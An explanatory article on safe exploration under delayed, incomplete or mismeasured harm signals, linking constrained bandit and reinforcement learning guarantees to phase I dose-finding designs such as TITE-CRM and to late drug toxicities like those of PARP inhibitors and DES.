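# Safe exploration when harm is delayed, partly observed or unmeasured

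## What safe exploration assumes about the harm signal

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error while keeping the resulting harm below some limit. The learner is usually a computer program, but it can also be a clinical trial that picks the next patient's dose from the results so far. After each action, the learner receives a reward and a second number, the *constraint cost*, which it treats as its measure of any harm the action did. It tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected or total constraint cost under a preset ceiling, the *harm limit*.

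If the learner maximises reward minus harm, its safety depends on how heavily somebody chose to weight harm against everything else, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A separate limit on harm avoids this dependence. The limit also applies during learning, so every intermediate policy has to be safe, as well as the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and the rest of safe reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning is machine learning from rewards).

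Researchers have proved strong theorems about safe exploration by assuming that the constraint cost is observed soon after the action, is observed for everyone the action affected, and measures the right thing. Any of these assumptions can fail outside a simulator. A side effect may take months to appear, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When an assumption fails, how much of a safety guarantee still holds depends on how the guarantee works.

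### Bandits and constrained decision processes

The simplest setting is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, or arms, and sees only that arm's result. The learner's *regret* is how much worse it did in total than if it had picked the single best arm in every round.

A constrained bandit adds harm to this. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (multi-armed bandits) by Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), the learner also sees a constraint cost between 0 and 1 for the arm it just played. The average constraint cost of the learner's *strategy*, meaning the probabilities with which it picks the arms, must not exceed the harm limit. The best fixed strategy is therefore often a random mix of arms. Suppose one arm has reward 1 and constraint cost 0.4, another has reward 0.2 and constraint cost 0, and the limit is 0.2.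 Always playing the first arm breaks the limit. Choosing between the two with a fair coin meets it exactly and earns an average of 0.6 per round, three times what the harmless arm earns alone.

In many problems an action also changes the situation in which the learner takes its next one. A car that brakes now is somewhere else a second later. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. There is a set of states; in each state the learner picks an action, receives a reward $r$ and a constraint cost $c$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions in every state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the problem is

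$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right)\le d .$$

The goal is to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total constraint cost at or below $d$. A bandit is the special case with a single state and one-step episodes.

A limit on expected cost holds for the average over many runs of the same policy, and any single run may go well past it. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, object that this is too weak for something like drug dosing, where a larger dose can make the outcome more variable as well as worse on average. They require the cost that actually occurs to stay under the limit with high probability. For example, a full dose with an expected constraint cost of 0.1, and noise of scale 0.1 around that, meets a harm limit of 0.2 on expected cost. To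 be 95% sure that the realised cost meets the limit under their condition, the learner has to allow for 0.1 + 0.245 = 0.345, and so must scale the dose's effect down to about 58% of the full one. Most of the literature nonetheless works with expected cost.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The stronger guarantee covers every step. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy it runs at every time step respects the limits. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no policy in the whole run has an expected cost above a limit.

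The weaker guarantee limits total *constraint violation*, the amount by which constraint cost exceeds the harm limit, added up over time. The learner may break the limit while it learns, but the total has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves that the total can grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. Leaving out constants, the bound on the total rises from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 1,000 after a million, while the bound on the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

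How the excesses over the limit are added up also matters. For two of their four algorithms, Efroni and colleagues bound the sum of the excesses alone. For the other two, which need less computation, they could bound only the signed sum, where an episode below the limit cancels one above it. Under a limit of 0.2, a learner that alternates between a policy of cost 0.4 and a policy of cost 0 keeps a signed total near zero while breaking the limit every other episode. If each episode is a different patient, treating one cautiously does not help the patient before.

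To rule out violations at every step, a learner needs a safe way to begin. Before the first observation, any action might be terrible, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. The usual solution is a *baseline policy*, a trusted way of acting that the learner starts from and can fall back on. Li and colleagues show how the safety guarantee depends on what the learner already knows. If it knows a policy strictly under the limit and that policy's constraint costs, their algorithm achieves zero violation with high probability. If it knows the policy but not its constraint costs, it can estimate them conservatively and still achieve zero violation. If it knows neither, it has to find a safe policy by trial and error, and they can guarantee only that total violation stays below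 a constant.

Sometimes a safe start is easy to find. For a self-driving car Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller, and in Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model the zero dose will do. But the start has to be *strictly* safe, with room to spare, and a little arithmetic explains why. The algorithm that Genalti and colleagues give for the every-step guarantee mixes a known safe strategy with the one it would otherwise like to play. Say the harm limit is 0.2, the safe arm costs 0.05, and a new arm could cost anything up to 1. If the learner plays the new arm with probability $p$, its expected cost is at most $0.05(1-p)+p$, which stays under 0.2 as long as $p$ is below about 0.158. So it may try the new arm in roughly one round out of six while knowing nothing whatever about it. If the safe arm cost exactly 0.2, $p$ would have to be zero, and the learner would never find anything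 out. (Whoever turns up in that one round out of six gets the untested arm at full strength. The expected-cost limit permits this.)

Requiring safety at every step also slows learning. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) prove a regret bound for the algorithm of that name. The bound is inversely proportional to the baseline's slack, so halving the slack doubles the bound. They also ran an earlier algorithm with a zero-violation proof, and its estimates of harm were so pessimistic that it chose the baseline policy for long stretches. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) find that the effect on regret depends on where the best action lies. If it is inside the limit by a margin the learner knows, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for similar bandits with no constraint. If it is exactly on the limit, their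 bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, again leaving out constants, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000.

### The certificate

These learners use some version of the same check to decide whether they may play an action. The learner averages the constraint costs it has seen from that action and adds a margin in case the average is too low. It may play the action only if the sum is at or below the harm limit. Zheng and Ratliff describe this as "pessimism in the face of cost uncertainty", and they pair it with optimism about reward so that the learner keeps exploring.

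The margin usually comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean. With $\hat c$ for the observed average, the check is

$$\hat c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\ \le\ d .$$

With 100 outcomes and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/200}$, or about 0.136. If the observed average is 0.05, the sum is 0.186, which is low enough to certify the action for a harm limit of 0.2 but not for a limit of 0.1, even though the observed average is only half of 0.1. Certifying it for 0.1 with the same observed average would require a margin of 0.05, which takes about 740 outcomes. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes.

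| Outcomes seen | Margin at 95% | Lowest limit certified if the observed average is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.186 |
| 740 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.064 |

These figures are for one check of one action. A learner checks many actions many times, and each check is another chance of error, so the published margins are wider. The margin in Genalti and colleagues is $\sqrt{4\ln(TKm/\delta)/n}$, for $T$ rounds, $K$ arms and $m$ constraints. With ten arms, one constraint and 10,000 rounds, the margin after 100 outcomes is 0.76, which certifies practically nothing. An arm with an observed average of 0.05 would need about 2,600 outcomes to pass a limit of 0.2. The formula is a worst case and sharper ones exist, but a guarantee for the whole run still requires considerably more outcomes than a guarantee for a single check.

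In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner must also allow for not knowing where its actions lead. Bura and colleagues add a margin for this on top of the one for cost. Vignola and colleagues instead draw enough random models of the environment that at least one is probably close to the truth, and accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in every model.

To get the weaker guarantee, an optimistic learner subtracts the margin instead of adding it, and plays any action that could still be safe. Suppose an arm's true average harm is 0.3 and the limit is 0.2. The optimistic learner keeps playing the arm until the margin falls below 0.1, which takes about 185 plays by the simple formula, and then drops it for good. Each play exceeds the limit by 0.1 on average, so the total violation from that arm stops at around 18. The pessimistic learner would have played the same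 arm in at most the small share of rounds that its safe strategy leaves room for. Both learners depend on the same average of observed harm and the same count of plays.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Many harms, such as liver failure, either happen or don't, so they are better described by how often they happen than by an average between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's margin is far too wide to be practical for certifying that such a harm is rare. The formula above would require about 184 million outcomes, all free of harm, to certify a rate below 1 in 10,000.

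A better bound uses the fact that no harm has been observed. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ completed trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) gives the example of 300 participants without a single adverse effect, which is still compatible with a rate of 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless outcomes, or roughly 47,000 trials if one harmful event occurs along the way. The testing can itself cause harm, since an action whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 will on average harm three people in 30,000 trials.

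The bound now depends on what we count in $n$. For example, an international guideline on long-term medicines, which the EMA (the European Union's medicines regulator) publishes, expects about 1,500 people to take a new drug before approval, but accepts 100 of them taking it for a full year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no more than 3%. That is the rule of three with $n$ = 100. Dividing 3 by 1,500 would give 0.2%, which would be wrong for any harm that takes most of a year to develop. The same guideline, in the copy from the FDA (the American regulator), warns that some serious effects may appear only after six months of treatment. The other 1,400 people provide evidence about early harms but almost none about late ones.

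So an outcome counts toward $n$ only if its *observation window* has closed, someone has recorded what happened, and the record is about the harm that the limit applies to. The observation window is the fixed period after an action during which someone records its harm.

### Prompt, complete and valid

The theorems assume these conditions, usually in a sentence or two of the set-up. In Li and colleagues' version, the learner observes a cost for each constraint at every step, and each observed cost equals, on average, the true cost of that action in that state. The harm signal is therefore prompt, complete and valid by assumption.

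**Prompt** means that the constraint cost arrives before the learner has to rely on it. Delay reduces $n$ to the number of outcomes that have already arrived, and a learner that counts *pending outcomes* (results of past actions that it has not yet seen) as harmless will certify actions it knows little about. If 20 results have arrived after 100 actions, the correct margin is 0.30 (for $n = 20$), not 0.136 (for $n = 100$). *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, notes that a limit on cumulative cost can account for harm that appears later in the process, since that harm still counts toward the total. However, harm that appears after the episode ends is left out because the learner is no longer keeping the total.

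**Complete** means that a constraint cost arrives for every action and for everyone the action affected. Under partial observation, the certificate covers only recorded outcomes and places no limit on the rest. Suppose 100 people receive a treatment and 80 of them report back, with an average cost of 0.05. If the other 20 all had the maximum cost of 1, the true average is 0.24, which exceeds a limit of 0.2 even before the learner adds a margin. Missing records also make rare harm harder to bound. If only one harmful event in ten is recorded, $n$ outcomes with no recorded harm bound the rate at $30/n$, so a bound that would take 30,000 outcomes with complete records takes 300,000. That calculation requires knowing what fraction of harmful events is recorded, which people seldom do.

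Loke and colleagues advise reviewers that when a study mentions no adverse effects, it is usually safest to assume that nobody looked for them or nobody recorded them. They cite evidence that active surveillance and checklists find substantially more harm than passive methods do. Because of the same ambiguity, *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* analysed each adverse event using only the studies that had reported on it. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives the sexual side effects of antidepressants as an example of a harm that routine monitoring can underestimate or miss entirely. *Missing data as data* gives the example that no burglary reports from 99% of a city is decent evidence that burglary is rare there, while no reports from 10% of it is not. A record can also be complete overall but have little data on some group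 within it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups by age or gender, so if 300 of 30,000 harm-free outcomes come from people over eighty, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that group is 1 in 100.

**Valid** means that the constraint cost measures the harm that the limit is meant to restrict. If it measures something else, the learner's estimate converges to the wrong number, and more data only makes the learner more confident in it. If an action's true harm averages 0.3 and the recorded quantity averages 0.05, then 740 prompt and complete observations will certify the action as safe under a limit of 0.1. None of these algorithms has a margin that covers this gap, because the margins account only for chance variation in the recorded quantity.

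A learner need not observe harm directly if it knows exactly how harm relates to something it does observe. In the bandit of Amani and colleagues, the learner observes only a loss and infers the constrained quantity from it, using a matrix that the model assumes it knows. Assuming the link is known may be reasonable when it is a law of physics, but it is a much bigger assumption when the link is a statistical association between an early blood test and a death years later, or a harm score that a program has learned from human judgments.

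## Dose-finding trials with late side effects

Cancer researchers have practised safe exploration for decades in phase I trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in humans. Doctors start at a low dose and raise it in steps, looking for the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose whose rate of serious side effects stays near a target. A side effect serious enough to count toward that rate, such as organ failure, is a *dose-limiting toxicity*, or toxicity for short. Doctors want the highest tolerable dose because they expect higher doses to work better against the tumour. That assumption suits chemotherapy better than drugs that work through the immune system, according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas, 2018).

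In bandit terms, each patient is a round and each dose is an arm. Harm is 1 if the patient has a toxicity and 0 otherwise. The harm limit is the target toxicity rate, usually 20% to 30% (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022, *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*). Doctors accept such a high limit partly because many of the patients have no other treatment left.

These trials are too small for the certificates that cautious bandit algorithms rely on. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*, give the usual size as 10 to 50 patients. With 30 patients on one dose, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.25, so a toxicity rate below 30% could be certified only if at most one of the 30 had a toxicity. Phase I trials therefore act on a best estimate with no margin added, and rely on small dose steps and stopping rules for protection. If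 the estimate is too low because late side effects have not yet been counted, there is no margin to absorb the error.

### One curve for all the doses

The *continual reassessment method*, or CRM, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, shares information between doses. Before the trial, the statisticians write down a guess $d_k$ at the probability of toxicity for each dose $k$, for example 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%. In the version that van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, describe, the model of toxicity is

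$$F(d_k,\beta)=d_k^{\exp(\beta)} .$$

With β = 0, the curve reproduces the guesses. With β = 0.5, the 25% guess drops to 10% and the 40% guess to 22%, and with β = −0.5, the 25% guess rises to 43%. Because the single parameter β moves the whole curve, a result at one dose changes the estimate at every other dose, including doses nobody has taken yet.

The statisticians start with a bell-shaped prior for β centred on zero and update it by Bayes' rule. The likelihood includes a factor of $F$ at the dose received for each patient with a toxicity, and $1-F$ for each patient without one. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target, though some trials use the highest dose whose estimated toxicity is below the target. Most trials add restrictions, such as not skipping an untried dose.

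The original method uses data only from patients who have completed their observation window. This is a minor inconvenience when the window is four weeks. But radiotherapy can cause damage six months or more after treatment, and waiting six months between patients would make the trial impractically slow.

### Partial credit for unfinished patients

Cheung and Chappell solved the problem of slowness in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000) with the *time-to-event* continual reassessment method, TITE-CRM. It lets patients enter while earlier ones are still under observation. A patient who has gone $t$ weeks of a $T$-week window without a toxicity gets the weight $w=t/T$. A patient who has a toxicity gets weight 1 at once. Writing $y_i=1$ for a toxicity and $x_i$ for the dose that patient $i$ received, the likelihood is

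$$L(\beta)=\prod_i \big[w_iF(x_i,\beta)\big]^{y_i}\big[1-w_iF(x_i,\beta)\big]^{1-y_i} .$$

A patient halfway through the window without a toxicity therefore contributes $1-F/2$, which counts as roughly half a safe result. At the end of the window, the weight reaches 1 and the formula becomes that of the ordinary CRM.

Zhou and Ji explain where the weight comes from. Suppose a dose causes toxicity within a window of length $T$ with probability $p$, and a share $\rho(t)$ of those toxicities appears by time $t$. The chance of reaching time $t$ without toxicity is then $1-\rho(t)\,p$. The correct weight is therefore $\rho(t)$, which equals $t/T$ only if toxicities are spread evenly over the window.

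Brock (2023), in *Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, reproduces a textbook example in which the weights lead the model to recommend a dose nobody has taken, before any patient has finished the window at any dose. The example uses the five guesses above, a 25% target and a 126-day window. Four patients took the third dose 73, 66, 35 and 28 days ago, and none has had a toxicity. Their weights add up to 1.6. The estimated toxicity of the third dose falls to 19% and that of the fourth is 28%, which is closer to the target, so the model recommends the fourth dose for the next patient. Brock describes this as exuberance that the lack of experience at the fourth dose should temper.

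Now suppose this treatment causes toxicity only in the last six weeks of the window. None of the four patients has reached that period, so the correct weight for each is zero. The model would then rely only on its prior, and the same selection rule would pick the second dose, two levels lower than the dose it picked when the model gave these patients weight.

### Twelve weeks and a patient every fortnight

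The same error builds up steadily in a trial that keeps recruiting. With a 12-week window and a new patient every two weeks, the first three patients are at weeks 6, 4 and 2 when the fourth arrives, and their weights already add up to one complete safe result. From the seventh patient on, each dose decision is made when five patients are unfinished, or fewer if any of them has had a toxicity, and a sixth has just reached week 12.

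Suppose again that all toxicity comes in the last third of the window, spread evenly between weeks 8 and 12.

| Weeks since treatment | Weight under TITE-CRM | Share of toxicity that would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| All five pending patients | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The patient at week 4 counts as a third of a safe result but provides no evidence of safety, because every patient reaches week 4 unharmed, including those who will have a toxicity in week 9. Together, the five pending patients count as two and a half safe results but provide only as much evidence as half a safe result.

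When the twelfth patient arrives, six of the eleven earlier patients have finished follow-up. Suppose all eleven took the same dose and two of the six had toxicities. Ignoring the dose-toxicity curve and the prior, the most likely toxicity rate for that dose is 24% with the TITE-CRM weights and 31% with the correct ones. If the target is 25%, investigators using the first estimate would stay at the current dose, while those using the second would consider a lower one.

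The error goes away as patients complete follow-up. By the end of the trial, every patient has either had a toxicity or has weight 1, so the final estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about timing within the window. But a wrong assumption can harm patients treated in the meantime, because their doses are chosen using interim estimates.

It is hard to find out how often the assumption of even timing is wrong. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 published trials in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*. Of the 61 trials that used TITE-CRM, 54% assumed even timing and another 15% used some other weighting. The published reports for 57% of the 61 trials did not give the times of toxicities, and the rest usually had too few toxicities to check the weights against. Only five of the 61 reported enough information for someone else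 to repeat the final analysis.

A trial can use other weights if its doctors know something about when side effects tend to appear. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that gives a patient 60% weight at 8 weeks, 80% at 12 weeks and full weight at 52 weeks. If toxicities were spread evenly over the year, the weight at 8 weeks would be about 15%. The 60% weight is right if three-fifths of the year's toxicities appear in the first 8 weeks, but far too high if the treatment mostly causes slow damage.

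### Pausing enrolment

The obvious alternative, pausing recruitment until the pending outcomes arrive, can more than double a trial's length. Yin and colleagues calculated that a TITE-CRM trial of cisplatin, gemcitabine and radiation for pancreatic cancer, which took about 75 weeks for 19 patients, would have taken 162 weeks if it had waited for complete follow-up each time. Zhou and Ji add that a trial on hold turns away eligible patients, some of whom are deteriorating quickly and have no other options. Waiting therefore also harms patients whom the trial never records.

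Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest deciding whether to pause by calculating the next dose twice, once as if every pending patient will have a toxicity and once as if none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting gains nothing. In the example of the twelfth patient, the observed toxicity rate could end up between 2 in 11 and 7 in 11 (18% to 64%), so a pause could well change the dose.

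A bandit algorithm with a zero-violation guarantee would have to use the upper figure. When five of eleven patients are pending, assuming the worst about them puts that figure above 45% even if no finished patient has had a toxicity, so a trial with a 25% target would have to wait for more results before raising the dose.

In practice, trials compromise by recruiting continuously but requiring a minimum follow-up before anyone gets a higher dose. The pancreatic trial required two patients to complete nine weeks at the lower dose first. Yin and colleagues reconstructed the sequence and found that the fifth patient received the higher dose when only one patient had completed nine weeks at the lower one. The published report did not explain why. Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have accepted 18 weeks of follow-up in total across several patients, which would give credit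 for partial follow-up under a rule meant to guard against doing so.

### Two radiotherapy trials in practice

Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe two trials that they designed. One, CHARIOT, adds a drug that blocks DNA repair to radiotherapy and chemotherapy in patients with oesophageal cancer, and monitors each patient for side effects for 24 weeks. At the start, when least is known about the combination's side effects, the first three patients complete all 24 weeks before any dose escalation. After that, patients enter one at a time, and the model uses whatever follow-up is available without waiting for the full 24 weeks.

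The second trial combined radiotherapy with olaparib, another drug that hinders DNA repair, in patients with lung cancer. It began with the older "3+3" rule, which treats patients in groups of three, but its investigators switched to TITE-CRM so that they could count late damage. De Haan, van Werkhoven and colleagues (2019), in *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy*, set the target at 15% and ran the window until a year after treatment. A patient's weight rises to 0.5 at three months after treatment and to 1 at a year, because the investigators expected early toxicities, such as blood disorders, to be about as common as late ones, such as lung inflammation.

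They also limited what the model could do. Nobody could receive a higher dose until at least three patients at the level below had gone three months past the end of treatment. The dose could rise by only one level between consecutive patients, but it could fall by any number of levels. A toxicity counted in full whenever it occurred, but if a patient took less than 80% of the planned olaparib without a toxicity, that patient's weight in the model stopped growing on the last day of full treatment.

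Early in the trial, these rules matter more than the weights. At three months each of the three patients has a weight of one half, so the model could allow an escalation after the equivalent of as little as one and a half safe results at the lower dose. But all three patients have got through the period in which half the harm should appear, which is much better than having three patients at week 4.

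### Eight designs compared

Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs for handling late toxicity, simulating 5,000 trials for each design in each scenario. Five of the designs, including two versions of TITE-CRM, fit a statistical model across doses. The other three mostly take the next dosing decision from a table prepared before the trial. Each trial had six doses and up to 30 patients, enrolled in groups of three. A new group started at the beginning of each six-week treatment cycle, and patients were followed for three cycles.

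No design was best in every scenario. When the lowest dose was correct, a two-parameter TITE-CRM chose it in 87% of trials, the one-parameter version in 80%, and a model that also used data on milder side effects in 41%. When the fourth dose was correct, the model that used milder side effects did best, choosing it in 62% of trials. A design that estimates the risk in each cycle separately chose it in 47%, and the other six designs, including both TITE-CRMs, chose it in less than 30%.

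Averaged over four scenarios, trials took 48 weeks with the one-parameter TITE-CRM and 70 weeks with a design that checks the best and worst cases for pending patients before escalating the dose. Both used about the same number of patients.

These figures come from trials with almost no stopping rules. Barnett and colleagues then added the usual rules and tested a scenario in which every dose was too toxic. The two-parameter TITE-CRM stopped for safety in just over 70% of trials, compared with 29% for the cycle-by-cycle design, which recommended the lowest dose in half of the trials. However, the two-parameter TITE-CRM also stopped for safety in half of the trials where the lowest dose was acceptable.

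This does little to settle the worry about late harm, because most of the harm in the main simulations comes early. Each cycle carries a third of the risk of the one before. A dose on target causes toxicity in 30% of patients in the first cycle, 7% in the second and 2% in the third, so 77% of all toxicity appears in the first third of the window. TITE-CRM assumes that toxicity is spread evenly over the window, so it gives a patient who has completed the first cycle a weight of one third. That weight is much too low here, which makes the trial more cautious. But Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in 36 trials in which 57% of severe toxicities came after the first cycle.

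### Weights that learn the delay

If fixed weights can be wrong in either direction, it makes sense to estimate when side effects occur from the trial's own data. Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) propose a way to do this in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*. In their simulated trials of 30 patients, with a 12-week window and a new patient every two weeks, the share of patients who received a dose above the maximum tolerated one fell from 34.0% with TITE-CRM to 20.2% with the new weights. The new method found the right dose about as often as TITE-CRM.

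Ameyor and colleagues write that under TITE-CRM a patient who completes follow-up without a toxicity gets weight 0, and they give such patients weight 0 in their own method as well. But in the likelihood Cheung and Chappell proposed, as described by Zhou and Ji, van Werkhoven and colleagues, and Brock, the weight of a patient without a toxicity rises to 1 at the end of the window. In the likelihood that Ameyor and colleagues print, a weight of 0 removes the patient from the calculation, so the method discards the best evidence that a dose is safe as soon as follow-up is complete.

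The weights for patients still in follow-up are also backwards. The new weight is the probability that a patient will have a toxicity before the window closes, but the likelihood uses it as the degree to which the patient counts as *safe*, so patients who are more likely to be harmed count as stronger evidence of safety. At a dose with a 25% risk, a patient treated today gets a weight of 0.25, a patient at week 6 gets 0.19 and a patient at week 10 gets 0.08. Ameyor and colleagues note that, under some simplifying conditions, their weight is the complement of the original one, but they treat this as a difference in interpretation.

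The printed formulas discard evidence of safety, but that may not explain the 40.6%, because the simulation program presumably followed some other rule. Under the formulas, the method would have been far more cautious than it was. If a trial ends with seven toxicities, about the average the paper reports, and everyone who finished safely is left out, the paper's curve and prior put the risk of toxicity above 50% even at the lowest dose. The trial would then have to recommend that dose. But in one of the paper's scenarios, the method correctly chose the fourth of five doses in 74% of trials, which the formulas can't produce.

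The program may have given finished patients full weight, in which case the gain would come from the pending ones. In these simulations the risk rises through the window, and at a dose with a 25% risk the five pending patients are worth about 1.6 safe results. TITE-CRM counts them as 2.5 and the new weights count them as 0.9. Part of the improvement would then come from correcting TITE-CRM's overcount, and part from extra caution unrelated to learning the delay. Until somebody reconciles the formulas with the code, the 40.6% is weak evidence for adaptive weights.

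Simpler methods can also be more cautious. Ameyor and colleagues included BOIN, a design that compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with fixed boundaries. BOIN overdosed fewer patients than the new method in all three scenarios (14.8% on average), but it found the right dose slightly less often in two scenarios and clearly less often in the third.

### Harm after the window closes

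Better weights can help only with toxicity that occurs inside the observation window. A patient who reaches the end of the window without toxicity counts as fully safe from then on. In the TITE-CRM trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed, the median window was 12 weeks and the range was 3 to 104. Wages and colleagues cite pooled data on 576 melanoma patients who took the immune drug nivolumab. Skin reactions appeared after a median of 5.0 weeks and kidney problems after a median of 15.1, so more than half of the kidney problems would have fallen outside a 12-week window.

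A trial's observation window can miss most of the severe harm. A trial of veliparib, a drug of the same class as olaparib, combined it with chest-wall radiotherapy in 30 women with breast cancer. MDedge's *Late toxicities with PARP inhibitor plus RT in inflammatory breast cancer* gives the window as six weeks of treatment and four of follow-up, during which toxicity stayed under the trial's limit. The share of women who had suffered at least one severe adverse event was 10% at one year, 16.7% at two and 46.7% at three, so even a one-year window would have made the treatment look acceptable. De Haan and colleagues report that the early results pointed to a maximum tolerated dose of 200 mg twice a day, and that the investigators cut it to 50 mg after considering the late damage.

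De Haan and colleagues used this case to argue for their own one-year window. Their lung trial ended at a very low dose. Without cisplatin, the maximum tolerated dose was 25 mg once a day, half the starting daily dose, and with cisplatin even that was too high, according to *Radiotherapy and olaparib in combination for carcinoma of the oesophagus*. But the review *PARP inhibitors combined with radiotherapy* reports that five of the 28 patients developed severe lung damage after the window had closed, between 1 and 2.8 years after treatment. Doctors saw it because the protocol had them examine lung patients for up to five years. Longer follow-up can't protect the people already treated, but it lets researchers correct the dose for later patients. It is still unclear whether the whole class of drugs carries this risk. The ASCO Post's *Toxicity concerns for PARP inhibition given concurrently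 with adjuvant radiotherapy* notes that another breast cancer trial, with olaparib, reported no severe late effects of treatment.

No realistic follow-up window would have caught the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, mainly to prevent miscarriage. In April 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on eight young women, born between 1946 and 1951, with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen in women that young. Seven of their eight mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group. That November the FDA warned doctors against giving the drug to pregnant women.

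The harm from DES took about two decades to appear, and it affected the daughters of the women who took the drug, whom a trial of the mothers would not have followed. It was also rare. The US National Cancer Institute puts the risk of this type of cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for daughters exposed before birth. Doctors in Chicago published a controlled trial of DES in 1953, in which about 840 women took the drug and it did not prevent miscarriages. Even if someone had followed their daughters, perhaps 400 of them, for 25 years with perfect records, the chance of finding no cases of this cancer would have been about two in three.

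Herbst and colleagues found the link by starting from the harm and working back to the drug. This was possible because the cancer was almost unknown in young women, so eight cases were enough to make doctors look for a cause. If DES had caused one extra case per thousand of some common disease, no one would have found eight patients in New England unusual.

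## Bandits with a trusted baseline and late feedback

Statisticians who design a dose-finding trial have to guess when side effects will appear, and a wrong guess can put patients on too high a dose. Some bandit algorithms need no such guess because their guarantees hold for any pattern of delays. The proofs show that delays worsen performance modestly if the learner only has to do well in the long run, but can worsen it enormously if the learner must also do no worse than existing practice while it learns.

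### What delay costs an ordinary learner

In a *stochastic* bandit, each arm's results come from a distribution that never changes. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds a term to regret in this setting. It also adds a term to constraint violation. The arm from earlier has an average harm of 0.3, above the limit of 0.2, and an optimistic learner drops it after about 185 outcomes. If the learner acts once a week and each outcome takes a year to arrive, it may play the arm another 52 times before it sees the 185th outcome. The delay raises total violation from the arm from about 18 to about 24, and the total stops growing once the learner drops the arm.

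In an *adversarial* bandit, the losses can change arbitrarily from round to round, as if an opponent had chosen them. A loss here is a single number between 0 and 1 that has to cover everything bad about an outcome. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in this case. Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* that a common way to handle delay is to run several learners in turn. With a one-year delay, 53 copies of an ordinary algorithm can rotate weekly, so that each copy sees its last result before it acts again. Over $T$ weeks, each copy acts about $T/53$ times and has regret of about $\sqrt{T/53}$. The 53 regrets add up to about $\sqrt{53T}$, roughly seven times what a single copy would have without delay. The delay keeps adding regret because an opponent can keep changing the losses faster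 than results come in.

When delays vary, regret depends on the total delay $D$, the sum of the delays of all the outcomes. Good algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{D}$, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If every outcome takes 52 weeks, $D$ is $52T$ and the bound is about $8.2\sqrt{T}$. The bound per week is then about 0.26 after 1,000 weeks and 0.08 after 10,000.

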